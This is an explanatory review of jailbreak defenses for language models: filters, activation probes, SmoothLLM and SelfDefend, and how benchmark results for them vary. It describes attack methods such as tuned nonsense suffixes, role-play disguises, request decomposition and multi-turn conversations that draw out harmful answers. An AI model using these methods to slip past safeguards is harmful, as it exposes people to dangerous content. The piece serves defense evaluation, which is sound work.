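# Do inference-time jailbreak defenses hold up under new models, attacks and definitions of harm?

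## What is an inference-time jailbreak defense, and what does its headline number claim?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for weapon designs or malware, but the training leaves gaps that attackers find with role-play, obscure languages, tuned strings of nonsense characters or long conversations that start out innocent. Inference means running a trained model, so an inference-time defense guards against jailbreaks while the model runs, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). The defense may be a filter on the text going in or out, a detector attached to the model's internal computations, or a second question to the model about its own answer.

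How well such safeguards work now affects when models are released. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Papers that introduce a defense tend to lead with one figure, how much the defense reduces the share of attacks that succeed. Following a single request through a protected system helps show what goes into that figure.

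### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user wants instructions for a chemical weapon and disguises the request as dialogue for a play. In a system that uses every kind of protection, an input filter, which is a separate classifier, first scores the prompt for harmfulness. If the score is too high, the system returns a stock refusal, and the target model (the language model being protected) never receives the request.

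The target model processes the prompt token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that hold intermediate results. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these activations, can raise an alarm at any token. Steering changes the activations to make a refusal more likely. Once the model has drafted an answer, a language model, often the same one, can run a self-check to judge whether the request or the answer is harmful. Finally, an output filter reads the answer, usually alongside the prompt, before the user gets it.

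Few real systems use the whole chain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic in which a probe first scores every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier and is the only stage that can refuse. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds some computing time but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the developers can set that stage to go off easily. On live traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

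### The families of defense

Filters are the oldest and most portable family of defenses, since they need only text. Llama Guard, a small language model that Meta fine-tuned as a filter, assigns a prompt, or a prompt and its answer, to a risk category.

A probe takes far less compute because it reuses activations the target model has already computed. In its simplest form, the score at each token is σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a more elaborate probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, which has about 350,000 trainable parameters and retains information from earlier tokens. It monitors Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, for signs of misuse for hacking.

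Steering defenses look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to ideas such as "this is harmful" or "this is a jailbreak", then strengthen or weaken them. One example given in *GUARD-SLM* (2026) is JBShield, which suppresses jailbreak-related activations as the model runs. Probes and steering both need access to the model's internals, so anyone who only rents a model through a web interface can't use them.

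Self-checks rely on a language model's own ability to recognize harmful content. In Self Defense, the target model rereads its finished answer and judges whether it is harmful. In SelfDefend, a later, separate system, a second model instance examines the request while the target model works on it.

Related methods change the prompt. A self-reminder adds an instruction to behave safely. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a few characters in each and takes a vote over the answers, on the theory that a finely tuned nonsense string will stop working when some of its characters change.

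### The measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that end in an answer judged harmful. The judge, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model with grading instructions, is part of the definition. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where G is the harmful goal.

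Papers also differ in whether they count attempts or goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually give the share of goals reached, and a goal may count as reached if any one of many attempts at it works. The two counts can differ greatly. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam and found that their probe cut successful, undetected attempts from 8.27% to 0.56% of all attempts. In the same experiment, the number of harmful behaviors with at least one undetected success fell from 77 to 16 out of 88, or 18%. Both counts fairly describe a strong result, but they give rather different impressions of it.

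ASR also doesn't separate attacks stopped by the defense from attacks the target model refuses on its own. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of these defenses, therefore reports a second number, the share of attacks that the defense lets through. In one of its tests, a filter let through 94% of the attacks, yet the ASR was 10%, the same as with no filter.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the defense blocks. It should be reported with every ASR because a filter that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. The rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. At a single setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in its main test, many of them borderline, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

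Filters and probes output a score and block when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless users. Developers normally set it by choosing a tolerable false positive rate on a sample of harmless traffic. In their early experiments, Cunningham and colleagues allowed 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, while Alfano and colleagues allowed 5% on deliberately difficult sessions. ASRs measured at these two settings are not comparable.

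AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. On a set of single cybersecurity requests, the Iris Cyber Probe had the best AUROC of all the detectors its authors compared, at 0.962. But three language-model classifiers beat it at thresholds that flag fewer than 10% of harmless requests, which is the range that matters to a company with paying users.

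### What "from 50 to 5 percent" leaves out

In an invented example, a team collects 200 harmful requests, wraps each in the same role-play template and sends each once to a target model. A judge marks 100 of the answers as harmful, an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. With the team's new filter switched on, the judge marks 10, an ASR of 5%. The filter also blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless questions, a false positive rate of 2%. In the paper's abstract, the team reports a tenfold reduction in jailbreaks.

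That reduction depends on the target model and on the attack suite, which is the set of jailbreak methods used in the test. If the target model already refuses most of these prompts and has an ASR of 6% without the filter, the filter can lower the ASR by at most 6 percentage points. The attack suite here is a single template, so a filter that had only learned to recognize that template would score just as well but be useless against any other disguise.

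The number of tries per request is also part of the attack. A headline figure of 5% on one try can describe two different situations. If each request has a 5% chance of getting through on every independent try, 40% of requests will get through within ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% within fifty. If instead ten of 200 requests always get through and the other 190 never do, the figure stays at 5% however many tries the attacker makes.

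The headline number also depends on the choice of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps in one published set of "harmful" prompts. A filter tuned to dangerous content would rightly let those through, so a set with many of them makes a good filter look worse than it is. If the requests were all blatant, even a poor filter would score well.

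The judge's mistakes feed directly into the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single try per request:

expected ASR = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The hit rate is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. Depending on these two rates, the attack success rates reported in the example, 50% without the filter and 5% with it, can reflect very different true rates. If the judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the true rates are about 53% without the filter and zero with it, so all ten remaining "successes" are grading errors. If the judge instead misses half of the harmful answers and never raises a false alarm, the true rates are 100% and 10%.

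Finally, the team picked a threshold. A stricter one might lower the ASR to 2% but block 10% of harmless requests. A company that can accept blocking only 0.1% of harmless requests would need a looser threshold, and more than 5% of attacks would then succeed.

### Five ways to test the claim again

The most limited re-test repeats the original set-up. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes two versions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A different team *reproduces* a result if it obtains it with the original authors' code and data, and *replicates* it if it obtains it with materials it developed independently. (ACM swapped the two terms that year, so older papers may use them the other way round.) Passing rules out a bug, a lucky draw or an unreported setting, but doesn't show that the result holds in other set-ups. Results can also differ between runs by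 chance. For example, 10 successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 9%, so a second run that finds 8% doesn't contradict the first. Many papers can't be checked even this way. Chao and colleagues complain of withheld prompts, closed code and commercial models that their owners keep changing.

Re-testing a defense on a new target model helps show whether the protection came from the defense or from the original model's tendency to refuse. A filter can be reused unchanged, but a probe or steering method generally has to be refitted, because the same activations can mean different things in different models. Success on the new model then supports the fitting procedure rather than the original fitted version. The new model must also be vulnerable to the attack without the defense, or the test can't show any improvement. In *JailbreakBench*, for example, one automated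 attack failed on every request against an undefended Llama-2.

Testing a defense on new attacks or new prompts shows how far it generalises. The attacker still knows nothing about the defense, but the material is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs in source or style from the detector's training data. A defense that passes responds to something broader than the wording of its training examples, though how much broader depends on how different the new material is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, lists robustness to such shifts as an open difficulty for both probes and language-model classifiers.

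An adaptive attack adjusts to the particular defense it faces, while a static attack is a prompt fixed in advance. Chao and colleagues note that replaying attacks found on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, because an attacker facing the defense would change strategy. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks from an adaptive red-teaming agent, but their paper makes clear that the agent had adapted to Beam and received no feedback from the probe, so the attacks were static with respect to the probe.

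The more effort testers put into an adaptive test, the stronger the evidence from passing it. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Cunningham and colleagues' systems, and nobody found a single strategy that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final version. However, an earlier version had also come through the official bounty programme without such a break, and experts working outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A failed search therefore never proves a system safe, since a single working attack found later would overturn that conclusion.

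The remaining re-test changes the definition of harm or the judge. A harm taxonomy defines the categories of content that count as harmful, and the judge applies it to actual answers. If the original researchers saved the model's answers, a new judge can score them without anyone running the model again. Passing shows that the reduction does not depend on one judge's quirks. This matters because judges vary widely in accuracy. The six automatic judges in *JailbreakBench* agreed with human labels between 56% and 91% of the time. A new taxonomy is a harder test because it may include kinds of harm that the designers never trained the defense to handle. Failure may then only mean that the defense does not cover those harms, as when a filter built for weapons content does not stop fraud.

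### What makes a re-test independent

An independent replication is, at minimum, a re-test by people who did not design the defense. It also matters whether the testers stand to gain from a particular outcome, and whether they used settings that the defense's designers would consider fair. Two of the most common sources of re-test numbers have problems on these points.

A paper that introduces a new method nearly always re-runs older rivals as baselines, and its authors have every reason to tune their own method and little reason to tune the others. Chouldechova and colleagues document a case involving attacks. Huang and colleagues had reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established rival, but they scored their own method on the best of 392 answers per request and the rival on a single answer. Researchers testing a defense can make a similarly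 misleading comparison, without any bad intent, by leaving a rival's threshold at its default. Alfano and colleagues state that their comparison probes share design features with published systems but do not reproduce them, so a low score for one of these probes is weak evidence about the original. A high score for a rival is better evidence when the paper's authors would have preferred a low one.

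The other source is papers that break a defense in order to introduce its successor, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their own company's previous system. Their testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the first version of the new one, roughly half the rate. The attacks on the old system are good evidence regardless of who found them, because others can check that they work. The comparison is weaker evidence, partly because the two designs guarded different target models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this makes little difference. Two vulnerabilities are also very few. If both systems had been equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still have occurred about a quarter of the time.

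Benchmarks that test many defenses are less exposed to these pressures, but they are not always neutral. *JailbreakBench* tests SmoothLLM, and Alexander Robey is an author of both, so its SmoothLLM results are not an independent replication. Its results for the perplexity filter, which blocks improbable-looking text, can count as one because that defense came from another group.

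## Do published reductions reappear when defenses are run side by side?

Testing defenses against the same attacks, with the same target model and judge, rules out differences in test set-up as the reason one defense scores better than another. Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 with thirteen defense configurations. Nine jailbreak attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, 23.7% of the time on average without a defense, and between 13.5% and 30.3% with one, depending on the configuration. The best configuration cut the average success rate by less than half, and the worst seemed to raise it.

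### Nine attacks on one model

Three of the attacks use fixed prompts: 1,000 jailbreaks shared online, 315 harmful requests in Bengali from MultiJail, and 600 conversations from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages. The other six start from 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GCG adds a string of nonsense characters tuned to the target model, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by trial and error. TAP uses a second language model to reword the request, LLM-Fuzzer varies templates written by people, and DrAttack breaks the request into innocent-looking parts. X-Teaming uses several language-model agents to plan a multi-turn conversation and revise it when it fails.

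GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The average weights every attack equally, whether it has 100 prompts or 1,000.

The table gives the main results. "Input" and "output" indicate whether a filter reads the prompt or the answer.

| Defense | Mean ASR | Mean ASR without ActorAttack | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 23.8% | – |
| GuardReasoner (input) | 13.5% | 13.4% | 28.0% |
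| WildGuard (input) | 14.3% | 14.2% | 35.2% |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 15.2% | 26.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 15.6% | 59.7% |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 22.9% | 64.0% |
| Llama Guard (output) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama Guard (input) | 22.7% | 22.8% | 70.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 24.0% | 95.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 23.0% | 49.0% |

GuardReasoner and WildGuard are language models trained as filters, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier from Meta. GradientCuff and GradSafe look for unusual gradients, which measure how the target model's output would respond to small changes. The study also includes versions of GuardReasoner and WildGuard that check outputs, and two versions of SelfDefend, which several of the study's researchers had helped design.

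The last column gives the pass rate, the share of attacks that a defense lets through. It is meant to separate the defense's work from the target model's own refusals, but it does so for only some of the defenses. For all three output filters, it equals the ASR in every one of the nine attacks, which makes sense only if the researchers counted the harmful answers that a filter missed and left out the refusals that it correctly let through. Llama Guard's pass rate falls from 70.4% to 22.5% when it reads answers instead of prompts, but its ASR hardly moves, so most of this apparent improvement comes from the change in what is counted. SmoothLLM's pass rate includes the effect of the target model's own training, because SmoothLLM decides whether to block by checking if the model refuses.

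### SmoothLLM's one terrible result

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomly changing about a tenth of the characters in one of GCG's nonsense strings nearly always stops the string from working. The defense sends N altered copies of the prompt to the target model and checks which answers look like jailbreaks, in practice by searching for stock refusal phrases. If more than half of the answers contain no refusal, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

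Suppose each altered copy independently fails as a jailbreak with probability α. The chance that the vote comes out safe is then

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N,

where t is the number of copies that fail and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote is safe 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.2, it is safe only 3.3% of the time. Voting thus amplifies whatever the copies already tend to do. This works well against a fragile string of characters, but a harmful request in ordinary prose usually survives a few typos, and then the vote favours the attacker.

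In the original tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in prose. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. They acknowledged that the defense reduced quality. With twenty copies of the prompt and 5% of characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

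In the side-by-side test, the GCG result held up reasonably well, as successes fell from 13 to 2 out of 100. The reduction for prose attacks did not reappear. TAP, which builds on PAIR, went from 13 successes to 14.

ActorAttack's success rate rose from 22.7% without a defense to 89.3% with SmoothLLM, and SmoothLLM ranks last only because of this attack. Across the other eight attacks, the average attack success rate with SmoothLLM is 23.0%, slightly below the 23.8% for the unguarded model and about the same as with GradSafe and Llama Guard. If ActorAttack were excluded, the perplexity filter would rank last.

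SmoothLLM reportedly quadrupled the success of ActorAttack, but it is unclear whether the defense really caused the increase. Wang and colleagues say SmoothLLM did poorly because character changes mainly disrupt nonsense suffixes. That explains why it wouldn't help against ActorAttack, but not why it would make the attack so much more successful. Variation in the attack doesn't explain the increase either, since every defense faced the same 600 fixed conversations.

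The voting rule is a partial explanation. If the target model refuses a prompt on some tries and answers it on others, SmoothLLM discards the refusals when they are the minority. An effect of this kind may be real, because SmoothLLM also raised the ASR on the 1,000 jailbreaks from the internet from 7.8% to 11.5%, which is more than chance would normally produce.

But discarding refusals can't turn a vague answer into a detailed one, and the ActorAttack figures would require that to have happened many times. SmoothLLM's pass rate for this attack is 89.3%, the same as the ASR, so all of the roughly 536 answers that got through must have received the judge's top grade. On the unguarded model, the same conversations received that grade only 136 times. On the shared internet jailbreaks, fewer than half of the answers that got through received it. The most likely explanation is an error in the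 re-implementation or the scoring, such as code that recorded every unblocked ActorAttack conversation as a success. The ASR also jumps on Vicuna, from 23.8% to 87.7%, and again equals the pass rate, but the same code would produce the same error on both models. Reading a few dozen of the answers could settle the matter. Until someone does, the 30.3% average is poor evidence that SmoothLLM does harm.

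### When there is little left to reduce

Without any defense, six of the nine attacks succeed against Llama-3-8B no more than 13% of the time, and AutoDAN succeeds on only 2 of 100 requests. Even a perfect defense would only reduce AutoDAN's successes from 2 to 0, and with 100 prompts that difference could be chance. When the undefended rate is this close to zero, good and bad defenses get nearly the same score, which is known as a floor effect.

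The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity among JailbreakBench's undisguised requests, and the filter then blocked nothing in eight of the nine attacks. Its attack success rate on AutoDAN was still 2%, which would look misleadingly excellent in a paper that left out the unguarded rate.

Even on GCG, the attack it was designed to catch, the perplexity filter blocked only 38% of prompts, and the attack success rate fell from 13% to 10%. The target model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. Robey and colleagues had found that a perplexity filter brought GCG's success rate close to zero on older models. In the newer study, the filter stopped 96% of the GCG prompts tuned against Vicuna, so how improbable the strings look seems to depend on the model they were made for.

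Floor effects also make the ranking depend mostly on a few attacks. LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, which succeed 49% and 91% of the time without a defense, account for two thirds of the unguarded average. Since almost no defense stops X-Teaming, much of the ranking depends on whether a defense recognises LLM-Fuzzer's prompts. Prompt Guard cut LLM-Fuzzer's success rate from 49% to zero, which accounts for about three quarters of Prompt Guard's total improvement. It also stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks from the internet, but it let through 94% of TAP's prompts. It seems to recognise familiar jailbreak templates but often misses harmful requests in unfamiliar wording.

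Newer target models can make the problem worse. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen attacks on ten unguarded models. One attack, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded 97% of the time on Llama-3-8B but never on OpenAI's o1-mini, so it would be useless for testing a defense on o1-mini.

### The attack that almost nothing stopped

X-Teaming had an ASR of 91% with no defense, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the defenses reduced it very little. Eleven of the thirteen configurations had an ASR of 91% or more. Nine of those eleven did slightly worse than no defense, but differences of a few points mean little because the attack writes new prompts for each system and the test used only 100 requests.

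X-Teaming still succeeded 95% or 96% of the time against the output versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, even though these filters see the whole conversation. The GuardReasoner version did better against ActorAttack's fixed conversations, cutting the ASR from 22.7% to 10.7%. This is probably because X-Teaming can revise its approach after a failure, although the two attacks differ in other ways too.

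GradientCuff was the main exception, with an attack success rate of 64%, compared with 85% for SmoothLLM. However, GradientCuff also blocked 8.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, the highest rate of any defense in the study.

The averages depend heavily on X-Teaming, one of the nine attacks. GuardReasoner's input version reduced the mean ASR from 23.7% to 13.5% across all nine, a cut of 43%. Without X-Teaming, the mean falls from 15.2% to 3.7%, a cut of 76%. The defense would have looked strong if tested on only the other eight attacks, and weak if the test had included three more attacks like X-Teaming.

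### A second benchmark, with a very different result for Llama Guard

Xu and colleagues call their evaluation framework Security Cube. Besides the attacks, they tested five defenses on Llama-3-8B and on Mistral-7B, with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. They report each defense's effect as a relative reduction:

defense success rate = (ASR without defense − ASR with defense) / ASR without defense

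This formula makes attacks of different strength comparable, but it hides the floor effect. On Llama-3-8B, Llama Guard scores 100% against both LLM-Adaptive, which had succeeded 97% of the time, and BON, which had succeeded 11%.

Llama Guard is the only defense in both studies, and its results differed widely between them. In the 2025 comparison, its input version lowered the mean ASR on Llama-3-8B from 23.7% to 22.7%, a relative reduction of about 4%. In Security Cube, it lowered the mean from 41.6% to roughly 17%, a relative reduction of nearly 60%.

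The choice of attacks explains some of the gap, but it remains on the four attacks the studies share. Security Cube's ActorBreaker and GPTFuzzer are versions of ActorAttack and LLM-Fuzzer by largely the same researchers.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Unguarded ASR, 2025 comparison | Cut by Llama Guard (input) | Unguarded ASR, Security Cube | Cut by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 10.0% | 0% | 15.5% | 67% |
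| MultiJail | 4.4% | 0% | 47.0% | 72% |
| ActorAttack / ActorBreaker | 22.7% | 3% | 68.0% | 52% |
| LLM-Fuzzer / GPTFuzzer | 49.0% | 8% | 23.0% | 96% |

Even without a defense, attack success rates depend heavily on the set-up. MultiJail is ten times as successful in one study as in the other, on the same target model. Wang and colleagues used only Bengali prompts and counted only top-graded answers as successes. For ActorAttack, they replayed conversations written in advance, while Security Cube allowed up to 20 turns per attempt. ActorBreaker's 68% success rate also shows that this kind of attack can draw harmful answers from Llama-3-8B much more often than the fixed conversations suggest. SmoothLLM's 89.3% is therefore possible, but hard to reconcile with the rest of the data.

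The two teams may also have used different versions of Llama Guard, in which case the table compares two different filters. The 2025 comparison used the original, built on a model with 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues cite the same original paper, but they report 15,317 MB of extra memory, which is more than a model of this size normally needs. If they counted in binary megabytes, that figure almost exactly matches the 16.07 GB that other researchers measured for Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter successor.

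Security Cube used GPT-4o as its main judge and Llama Guard as a second, and called in people when the two disagreed. If Llama Guard misses a harmful request when used as a filter, it may also miss the harm in the resulting answer when used as a judge. Human review would catch some of these cases, but only where GPT-4o had flagged the answer.

The top inference-time defense in Security Cube was a probe called Hidden State Guard. It cut the success rate of ten of the thirteen attacks on Llama-3-8B by 100%, and its average reduction was 92%. A self-reminder did almost as well on this model. Aligner, which rewrites answers with a second language model, averaged 39%. Security Cube did not adequately check for false alarms. It measured the effect on harmless use with mathematics, logic and football questions, which look nothing like dangerous requests, so a probe could pass while blocking every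 innocent question about poisons or computer viruses.

Even so, Hidden State Guard cut ActorBreaker by only 46%, and Aligner cut it by 2%. Both studies found multi-turn attacks the hardest to stop, or close to it, although they tested only one defense in common and used different requests.

### An earlier benchmark that counted false alarms

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tested fifteen defenses purely as detectors, measuring how many malicious and harmless prompts each one flagged. The study doesn't measure attack success rate, so the target model's own refusals don't limit how much improvement a separate filter can show. The test data contain 2,220 malicious prompts and almost 20,000 harmless ones. Many of the malicious prompts are undisguised harmful questions, which a filter trained to recognise harm should catch more easily.

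SmoothLLM caught 71% of the malicious prompts and Llama Guard 2 caught 69%. Judging by the study's precision figures, however, SmoothLLM also blocked about 17% of the harmless prompts, compared with only 1.5% for Llama Guard 2. Zizzo and colleagues note that SmoothLLM did especially badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, and that the original paper's evaluation had not revealed this weakness. In that evaluation, Robey's team did report a loss in the model's task performance, but they tested a narrower range of harmless prompts. SmoothLLM also took 18 seconds per prompt on the test hardware, compared with 0.14 seconds for Llama Guard 2.

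The perplexity filter did even worse. On the part of the test made up of datasets the team had held out from training, it performed worse than blocking prompts at random, catching one of 376 malicious prompts and blocking around 15% of the harmless ones.

The study's most surprising finding is that a small classifier did better than most of the large and commercial systems. The team trained several small text models on part of their data. One of them, DeBERTa, needs less than half a gigabyte of memory, yet on the datasets set aside from training it caught 91% of malicious prompts while blocking about 3% of harmless ones. Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations. Either public datasets represent real attacks well, in which case small classifiers are good enough, or larger models do generalise better and the public data are too narrow to show it. The second seems more plausible, because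 the test prompts may not have been very new to the classifiers. About half of the 376 malicious test prompts are jailbreaks that users typed into a public demo of Vicuna in March and April 2023, and about a quarter come from online collections of role-play jailbreaks. The training data include 652 jailbreaks gathered from websites and forums between December 2022 and May 2023.

The study's results for two commercial services are unreliable. It reports a detection rate for OpenAI's moderation service of 17% on one part of the data, 7% on the other and 85% on both combined, which is arithmetically impossible. The figures for Microsoft's Azure service have a similar inconsistency. The combined figures for SmoothLLM and Llama Guard 2 are consistent with their figures for each part.

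### Where the rankings agree

The 2025 comparison and the IBM study both rank the perplexity filter at or near the bottom for catching attacks. Both also found that SmoothLLM stops more attacks than Llama Guard used as a prompt filter, although both count the target model's own refusals as attacks SmoothLLM stopped. False alarms would probably matter more than this difference to a company choosing between SmoothLLM and Llama Guard.

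The studies got different results for how often the perplexity filter blocks harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues found that it had the lowest false positive rate of their thirteen configurations on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the IBM study, it blocked roughly 10% of harmless prompts in one part of the data and 15% in the other. One team computed perplexity with Llama 2 and the other with the much older GPT-2, and they set their thresholds using different sets of requests. The harmless prompts also differed. OR-Bench consists of fluent questions, while the IBM data also include long task instructions and chat messages, which can have high perplexity without being suspicious.

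Rankings can even reverse within a single study, depending on the measure. Wang and colleagues also calculated an overall score that weights ASR, pass rate, added delay, memory use and false positives equally. GuardReasoner's input version, which had the lowest ASR, comes last on this score because it is slow and needs a lot of memory. Prompt Guard comes first, although it lets through 60% of attacks.

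## Do self-checks and protective prompts keep their gains?

A company that doesn't want to train or host a filter can ask a general language model to check requests and answers, or tell the target model to be careful. Both options are cheap, but a prompt that fools a model into answering may also fool the same model into approving the request or the answer when it is used as the filter. The usual reply is that judging a finished answer is easier than resisting a cleverly worded prompt, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material in some readable form to be useful.

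### Self Defense: a question about the finished answer

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest kind of self-check. The target model answers the prompt. The system then pastes the answer, without the prompt, into a short question about whether the text is harmful, and sends this to a fresh copy of the model or to a different model. If that model judges the answer harmful, the user never sees it.

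The team tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. When the question about harm came after the answer being checked, each model caught 98% of its own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged no harmless answers, and Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own. Putting the question first hardly changed how many harmful answers the models caught, but Llama 2 then flagged 42% of its harmless answers, including one on how to open a spreadsheet.

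Phute and colleagues described this as an attack success rate of "virtually 0". However, catching 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. The answers were also fairly easy to judge. For Llama 2, the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful ones. They tried to include GCG's tuned nonsense strings, but couldn't get the attack to work.

In an early large comparison, *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) listed Self Defense and self-reminders among the known defenses but tested neither. The closest method they tested was Bergeron, in which a second language model helps the first recognise dangerous material. They replayed prompts that had already jailbroken the unguarded model, which avoids the floor effect but gives the attacker no chance to react to the defense. On average, Bergeron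 let through 10.8% of these prompts on Llama 2 7B, 16.9% on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on Vicuna 7B. The Llama 2 average counts one attack as zero because it had no successes to replay, and excluding that attack raises the average to 12.2%. Bergeron also accepted at least 98% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, and the researchers judged it the best of the seven defenses they tested.

That conclusion was reasonable in early 2024, but the test didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous or attacks that adapt to the defense. Later work on SelfDefend covers both.

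### SelfDefend: a second model that reads the request

*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) moved the check to the request, so that it can run while the target model is writing. The system sends the user's prompt to two model instances at once. One writes an answer, which the system holds back until the other has checked the prompt. If the checker finds nothing wrong, it outputs "No" and the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part.

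The checker's instructions come in two versions. In the direct version, the checker must quote the part of the prompt that breaks the rules. In the intent version, it must summarise in one sentence what the user really wants, then judge the summary. The intent version is meant for attacks such as DrAttack, which break a request into innocent-looking pieces so that the checker has nothing incriminating to quote.

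With GPT-4 in both roles, the direct version cut the mean attack success rate over ten kinds of attack from 31.5% to 5.0%. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the intent version cut it from 65.5% to 23.6%, while the direct version lowered it only to 59.8%. For nine of the ten attacks, any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, so some of these answers may have been useless to an attacker.

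Because GPT-4 was expensive, the team also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate its verdicts on almost 39,000 prompts. When these smaller checkers protected GPT-3.5, the mean ASR fell to 15.4% with the direct version and 12.8% with the intent version. The share of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts answered dropped by at most three percentage points.

### What happened to SelfDefend in the 2025 comparison

The 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues included both versions. Five of its six authors also wrote the SelfDefend paper, so it is not an independent replication. But they had no incentive to make their own system look bad, so SelfDefend's poor results are more credible than its good ones.

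| Attack | Llama-3-8B, unguarded | Direct | Intent | Vicuna-13B, unguarded | Direct | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 82.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| GCG | 13.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 89.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| DrAttack | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 78.0% | 33.0% | 1.0% |
| ActorAttack | 22.7% | 13.3% | 15.2% | 23.8% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| X-Teaming | 91.0% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
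| Mean of all nine attacks | 23.7% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 62.3% | 24.0% | 19.9% |
| Mean without X-Teaming | 15.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 58.1% | 15.0% | 10.4% |

(The paper gives Vicuna's unguarded mean as 64.9%, but the nine rates it lists average 62.3%.)

On Llama-3-8B, the intent version reduced the mean ASR by 37%, much less than the 81% that the fine-tuned intent checker had achieved on GPT-3.5. Most of the difference comes from X-Teaming, the adaptive multi-turn attack, and from how rarely the other attacks succeed on Llama-3-8B even without the defense. On Vicuna, which is easier to jailbreak, the reduction is 82% excluding X-Teaming, so the original gain reappears on the older kinds of attack. The intent version gives no gain against X-Teaming, perhaps because each message in a gradual conversation can have an innocent-sounding intent.

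The checker seems to have behaved much as before. Both papers used the same 315 harmful requests in Bengali. The fine-tuned direct checker missed 71% to 75% of them across runs in the 2024 paper, and the direct checker in the 2025 paper missed 74% to 75%. The intent checker missed 57% to 60% in 2024 and 57% to 58% in 2025. These close results suggest that the later study used the fine-tuned checkers rather than GPT-4. Their training prompts were all in English, which probably explains their poor results on Bengali.

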